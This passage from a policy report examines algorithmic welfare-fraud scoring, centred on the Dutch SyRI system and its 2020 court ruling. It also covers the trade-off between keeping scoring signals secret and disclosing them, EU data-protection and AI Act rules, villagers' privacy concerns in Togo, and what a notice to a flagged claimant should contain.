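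If the score still ranks families correctly but is too high or too low overall, the office only needs to recalibrate it, for example by moving the threshold after a hot summer. Refitting changes the weights and costs more. McCormick (2024) treats recalibrating and refitting as competing investments. That framework is for researchers who estimate statistics from partly predicted data, but an office with a fixed survey budget faces a similar choice.

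The office should replace a model only if the new one does better on interviews that neither model was trained on, since the Haitian results show that newer is not always better. Those interviews should come from the most recent year, because the model that does best within one year can fail in another, as the World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* warns based on an international contest in estimating poverty. Andhra Pradesh could apply both requirements when it recalibrates its Family Score.

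The office should drop a signal if leaving it out does not increase errors on the fresh survey. It should also drop a signal for any group in which the signal no longer ranks people, even if it still works for everyone else. The office can drop grid readings for solar homes without waiting for a survey, because it already knows why those readings are wrong.

Before launch, the office should also write down the error rate at which it will stop using the whole score. A reasonable limit is the error rate of the simpler rule the score replaces. If the score's error rate exceeds that limit, the office should stop using the score to remove anyone and keep paying current recipients until a corrected score has passed a new test.

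## Explaining a score and letting people contest it

Appeals can reveal errors in a score only if people know that the office scored them and which records it used. Before launching the score, the office has to decide what to tell people, what a flag may lead to, and who has to prove what. The Dutch government told people almost nothing about SyRI, its system for detecting benefit and tax fraud, and a court ended its use in 2020 largely for that reason.

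### How SyRI worked

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") had a legal basis from 2014 and grew out of earlier projects such as Waterproof, which used water readings. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) lists the 17 categories of data that officials could link: work, fines and other sanctions, tax, property, grounds for exclusion from benefits, trade, housing, identity, civic integration, compliance with the law, education funding, pensions, duties to look for work, debts, benefits and subsidies, permits, and health insurance.

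The list doesn't name water or electricity, but the housing category covers any data that can establish where someone actually lives. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020), the State gave low water use as an example of what could lead to a flag.

A SyRI project began when two or more agencies, such as a city and the tax office, asked the minister of social affairs to analyse an area. A foundation that handles data for local authorities merged their files, replaced names and addresses with codes, and ran the records through a risk model. It then decoded the flagged cases and sent them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who removed obvious mistakes. In Braun's *High-Risk Citizens*, a ministry spokesman gives a hypothetical example of such a mistake, in which a model that doesn't know about retirement homes suspects the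 residents of hiding a shared household because they all have the same address. The remaining cases became risk reports, and the agencies had to investigate before they could penalise anyone.

The model gave points for each indicator and flagged cases that reached a cut-off. The State told the court that rarer indicators earned more points, but rarity alone is a poor measure of how strongly an indicator suggests fraud. In the invented benefit office, low water use was strong evidence because it was 12 times as common among claimants who lived elsewhere as among the others. A medical device that 6% of both groups own would be about as rare as a low reading but would not be evidence of fraud. Nobody outside the government could check whether the model gave points for rare indicators unrelated to fraud, because the indicators and points were secret.

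The judgment lists five SyRI projects since 2015, in Eindhoven, Capelle aan den IJssel, Haarlem and two parts of Rotterdam. AlgorithmWatch reports that the agencies carried out only two and cancelled the rest. The ministry told Braun that it had results only for Capelle, where SyRI produced 113 risk reports. Investigators found no violation in 62 of them (55%). The others led the authorities to stop or recover payments worth 496,000 euros, a sum that includes expected future savings.

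The newspaper De Volkskrant, whose 2019 research AlgorithmWatch cites, concluded that SyRI had found no new fraud. Both accounts could be true if the Capelle violations were honest mistakes or cases the agencies already knew about, but the published figures don't show whether they were, or how many violations a random selection of addresses would have found.

### The 2020 judgment

A coalition of civil-rights groups sued the State, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. The court agreed with the State that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim, that the government may use new technology for it, and that the need was pressing enough to justify some intrusion. But it decided that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

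- The law didn't explain which facts pointed to a higher risk, how the model worked or how the inspectorate had validated it. The State described the model as a simple decision tree, but the judges couldn't verify this.
- Nobody had to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or produced a report on them. The ministry announced each project in the official gazette, and people could ask to see the register of reports. A report could stay there for two years, and the police and prosecutors could request it. The court found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a report they didn't know about.
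- The State had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court saw a risk that the model linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background, and nobody could check whether the safeguards removed that risk. It did not find that SyRI had in fact discriminated.
- Each agency judged for itself whether its own data were necessary. No independent body weighed the combined intrusion beforehand.

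The court objected to secrecy without compensating legal safeguards, but it did not require full publication. It refused to order the State to release the models from two projects because the claimants could use a separate administrative procedure. It also left open whether a risk report counts as an automated decision under data protection law. It declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect, but left in place the section that lets agencies exchange data to fight fraud.

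### Neighbourhood projects after the ruling

Agencies kept linking data. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* describes an investigation, conducted with the Dutch programme Argos, that began when Utrecht disclosed that it was predicting welfare fraud in Overvecht, a low-income neighbourhood. The reporters found that agencies had singled out dozens of poor neighbourhoods in the same way. The data included water and electricity use, age, gender, vehicles, bank accounts and debts. One indicator was being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare. The benefits authority also selected addresses using the risk model from the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud.

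The authorities chose an apartment building in Zaandam, near Amsterdam. A mother of three told reporters that inspectors barged in, went through the family's laundry, checked the electricity meter and asked whether her husband was having an affair. Her account is anonymous, and the reporters don't say what caused the flag.

Lighthouse Reports calls these projects a slightly adapted SyRI. The ruling alone doesn't make them illegal, because the court left the data-sharing section in force, but the court's objections to hidden indicators and to residents not being informed would apply to them too. The social affairs minister, Carola Schouten, responded by announcing an external review. *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021) describes the legislation that the government proposed after the judgment as arguably more invasive than SyRI.

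### Should the rule stay secret?

The ministry told campaigners that if it revealed the data it was looking for, lawbreakers "would know exactly on which stored data they would have to concentrate". Critics answer that nobody can check or contest a hidden rule. AlgorithmWatch adds that many of the signals were already known, and that a cheat would be unlikely to leave a tap running to raise their water use.

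The last point is weak. A tap running at six litres a minute uses 2.4 cubic metres, the assumed monthly average for one person, in under seven hours. At an assumed 2 euros per cubic metre, this costs about 5 euros a month. Other signals cost more to change.

| Signal | How a cheat could change it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low water use | Run a tap for seven hours a month | About 5 euros a month |
| Fast-growing bank balance | Keep the money in cash | Risk of theft |
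| Several vehicles and garages | Register them in relatives' names | Fees, and trust in the relatives |
| Housing allowance for a home the claimant owns | Transfer the home | Fees, and possible loss of the home |

The ministry's worry is therefore justified for water readings. The Kenyan experiment supports it more generally, since disclosing an ordinary rule made the rule less accurate. But secrecy protects only what people don't know and can't guess, and the Dutch government had used low water consumption as a signal since 2005. A signal that is well known and easy to fake will mostly flag frugal people who have no reason to fake it.

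Secrecy also harms people whom the score wrongly flags. Suppose an office accuses a claimant who lives alone of living with a partner. No document shows where she slept each night, so she can't prove that she was at home. If the office tells her that it relied on a water reading of 0.4 cubic metres in March, she can show her gym membership to explain the low reading or ask for a meter test.

Suppose the invented benefit office, which flagged 485 honest claimants and 180 who lived elsewhere, stops the benefit of anyone who can't clear themselves. Assume that 40% of the honest claimants can clear themselves when the signal is secret and 90% when they know it. Assume also that 5% of those who lived elsewhere wrongly clear themselves when the signal is secret and 15% when they know it.

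| | Signal secret | Signal disclosed | Disclosed, and half the cheats fake their readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants who lose the benefit | 291 | 49 | 49 |
| Cheats who lose the benefit | 171 | 153 | 77 |

Even in the last column, disclosure keeps 242 honest claimants from losing the benefit and lets 94 more cheats keep it. On these assumptions, secrecy is better only if stopping one cheat is worth cutting off more than about two and a half honest claimants.

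The burden of proof matters even more than disclosure. Only 27% of the flagged claimants live elsewhere, so a flag does not justify making people prove their innocence. If the office has to show that a claimant lives at another address, for example by finding her belongings there, few honest people lose money under either policy. In Telangana, by contrast, Bismillah Bee had to trace the car's real owner herself.

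A workable compromise is to tell everyone which signals the office uses, tell each affected person their own values, and give the full formula to a court and an independent auditor. People will compare notices and work out some of the weights, so the office should rely less on signals that cost 5 euros to change.

### What European Union law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to face decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected the argument that the agency only calculates a number and the lender decides. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the court held the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly"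 on it.

In a second case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by the company Dun & Bradstreet. The EU Court of Justice ruled that such a customer is entitled to an explanation good enough to understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data (quoted in datenschutz notizen, *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*), so a general description of credit scoring is not enough. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it can't simply refuse but must take the matter to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's (MLex, 2025).

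These rulings help a person refused by a phone-based lender more than they help someone flagged by a system like SyRI, where officials reviewed the cases before anyone acted. The GDPR also lets governments restrict some of these rights by law, for instance to prevent crime.

The EU's AI Act adds a ban on social scoring. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies when a system evaluates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate, unjustified or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. The European Commission interprets the ban in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), but only courts can give a binding interpretation. One of the Commission's examples is a welfare agency that uses unrelated data to estimate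 fraud among people who receive household allowances, according to Mondaq's *Boundaries of AI*. Gulf Times' *EU sets out guidance on banning harmful AI uses* lists origin, skin colour and behaviour on social networks as examples of unrelated data for scoring loan default or welfare fraud.

How far this applies to utility, land and phone records is debatable. A land title is direct evidence of wealth, and a water reading is at least some evidence of whether anyone lives at an address. The number of people an applicant phones is only statistically correlated with repayment, so phone-based credit scores are harder to defend. A fixed limit that officials set themselves, such as 200 kWh, probably isn't an AI system, so the Act would not apply to it.

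The Act allows other uses, including credit scoring and decisions on who is eligible for public benefits, but regulates them as high-risk. Providers of such systems must manage risks, test their data and allow human oversight. In July 2026 the European Union postponed these duties because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on social scoring |
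| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general starting date |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for benefit decisions and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2030 | The same rules for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

A private lender that launches a score before December 2027 doesn't have to comply unless it later changes the design significantly. This could discourage lenders from updating outdated scores, making them less accurate. The same amendments allow providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect bias, so some lenders will no longer have to guess it from names and addresses.

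Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to a clear explanation of the main elements of a decision that seriously affects them, and of a high-risk system's role in it. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions in which a human took part, according to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*. It is unclear when the right takes effect. The article falls under the Act's general start date of August 2026, because the amendments postponed only three sections of another chapter. But one of those sections defines which systems are high-risk, so a company could argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

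### What villagers in Togo worried about

Data laws mostly reflect the concerns of lawyers and privacy specialists. In *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, Kahn, Pere and colleagues (2024) asked people in rural Togo about the use of phone records in the Novissi cash programme. They spoke with 124 villagers between 2021 and 2023, 32 of them specifically about privacy.

In the first interviews, held by phone, many people struggled with the privacy questions because they didn't know what an operator records. Some thought the records included what callers said. The team then made pictures showing what the records do and don't contain, and used them in face-to-face interviews in local languages.

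Privacy specialists tend to worry that governments or companies will identify people from their records, track them or use the data for new purposes. The villagers worried mainly about people close to them, and spoke of shame, jealousy and losing control of their own affairs. Both groups wanted to keep helpful uses of the data and prevent harmful ones.

Thirty-two interviews can't show how common each worry is in Togo. Two of the researchers, Aiken and Blumenstock, had helped design Novissi, and people who hope for aid may hesitate to criticise the programme. The villagers' lack of concern about surveillance doesn't make it harmless, since few of them knew at first what the records could reveal. The findings are most useful as a warning about how an office delivers its decisions. Novissi told people by text message whether they were eligible, and where people share a phone, a husband or neighbour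 may read the message first.

### What a notice should contain

An adequate notice has six parts. Suppose the office is about to stop paying benefits to Salma's household because the land register still lists the village plot that Karim sold.

| Part | What the notice to Salma's household would contain |
|---|---|
| Signal | Land registered to a member of the household |
| Value | One plot in Karim's home village |
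| Source | The land register, which the office matched to Karim by name and year of birth |
| Inference | Owning land adds 30 to the score. The score is 116 and the limit is 100. Without the land it would be 86, and the household would qualify |
| How to correct it | Show the handwritten sale document, name the buyer, or ask for a visit |
| Next step | The benefit continues until an official has checked the record |

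The value and the source let people spot different errors. A family can compare a recorded meter reading with its own meter, and a man matched to a stranger's land record by name can see that the plot isn't his. The inference shows whether a correction is worth the trouble. If the score would still be 110 without the land, Salma doesn't need to make a trip to find the document.

The office should ask how each person wants to receive notices, and offer a sealed letter or a private conversation as well as a text message. It should write notices in the languages people read and explain in a sentence what the record contains, for example that a call log doesn't include what anyone said.

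Until an official has checked the record, a flag should lead only to this notice and a request for information. The official needs access to the original record, the power to overrule the score, and enough time to visit if the documents are inconclusive. Requiring written reasons for upholding a flag would be safer than requiring them for overruling one, as in Telangana. The expense is probably manageable because the Capelle project brought in about 4,400 euros per risk report, including reports where nothing was found, which would pay for a careful check of each one.

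Police can't always give notice in advance, because a cannabis grower who was warned would move the plants. But they can tell people once an investigation ends, which the SyRI law didn't require, and delete the data of those who did nothing wrong.

New applicants have no benefit to keep while they wait, so the office needs a deadline for checking the records they dispute. If it hasn't checked a record within, say, 30 days, it should start paying as though the applicant were right, and stop only if a later check proves the applicant wrong.
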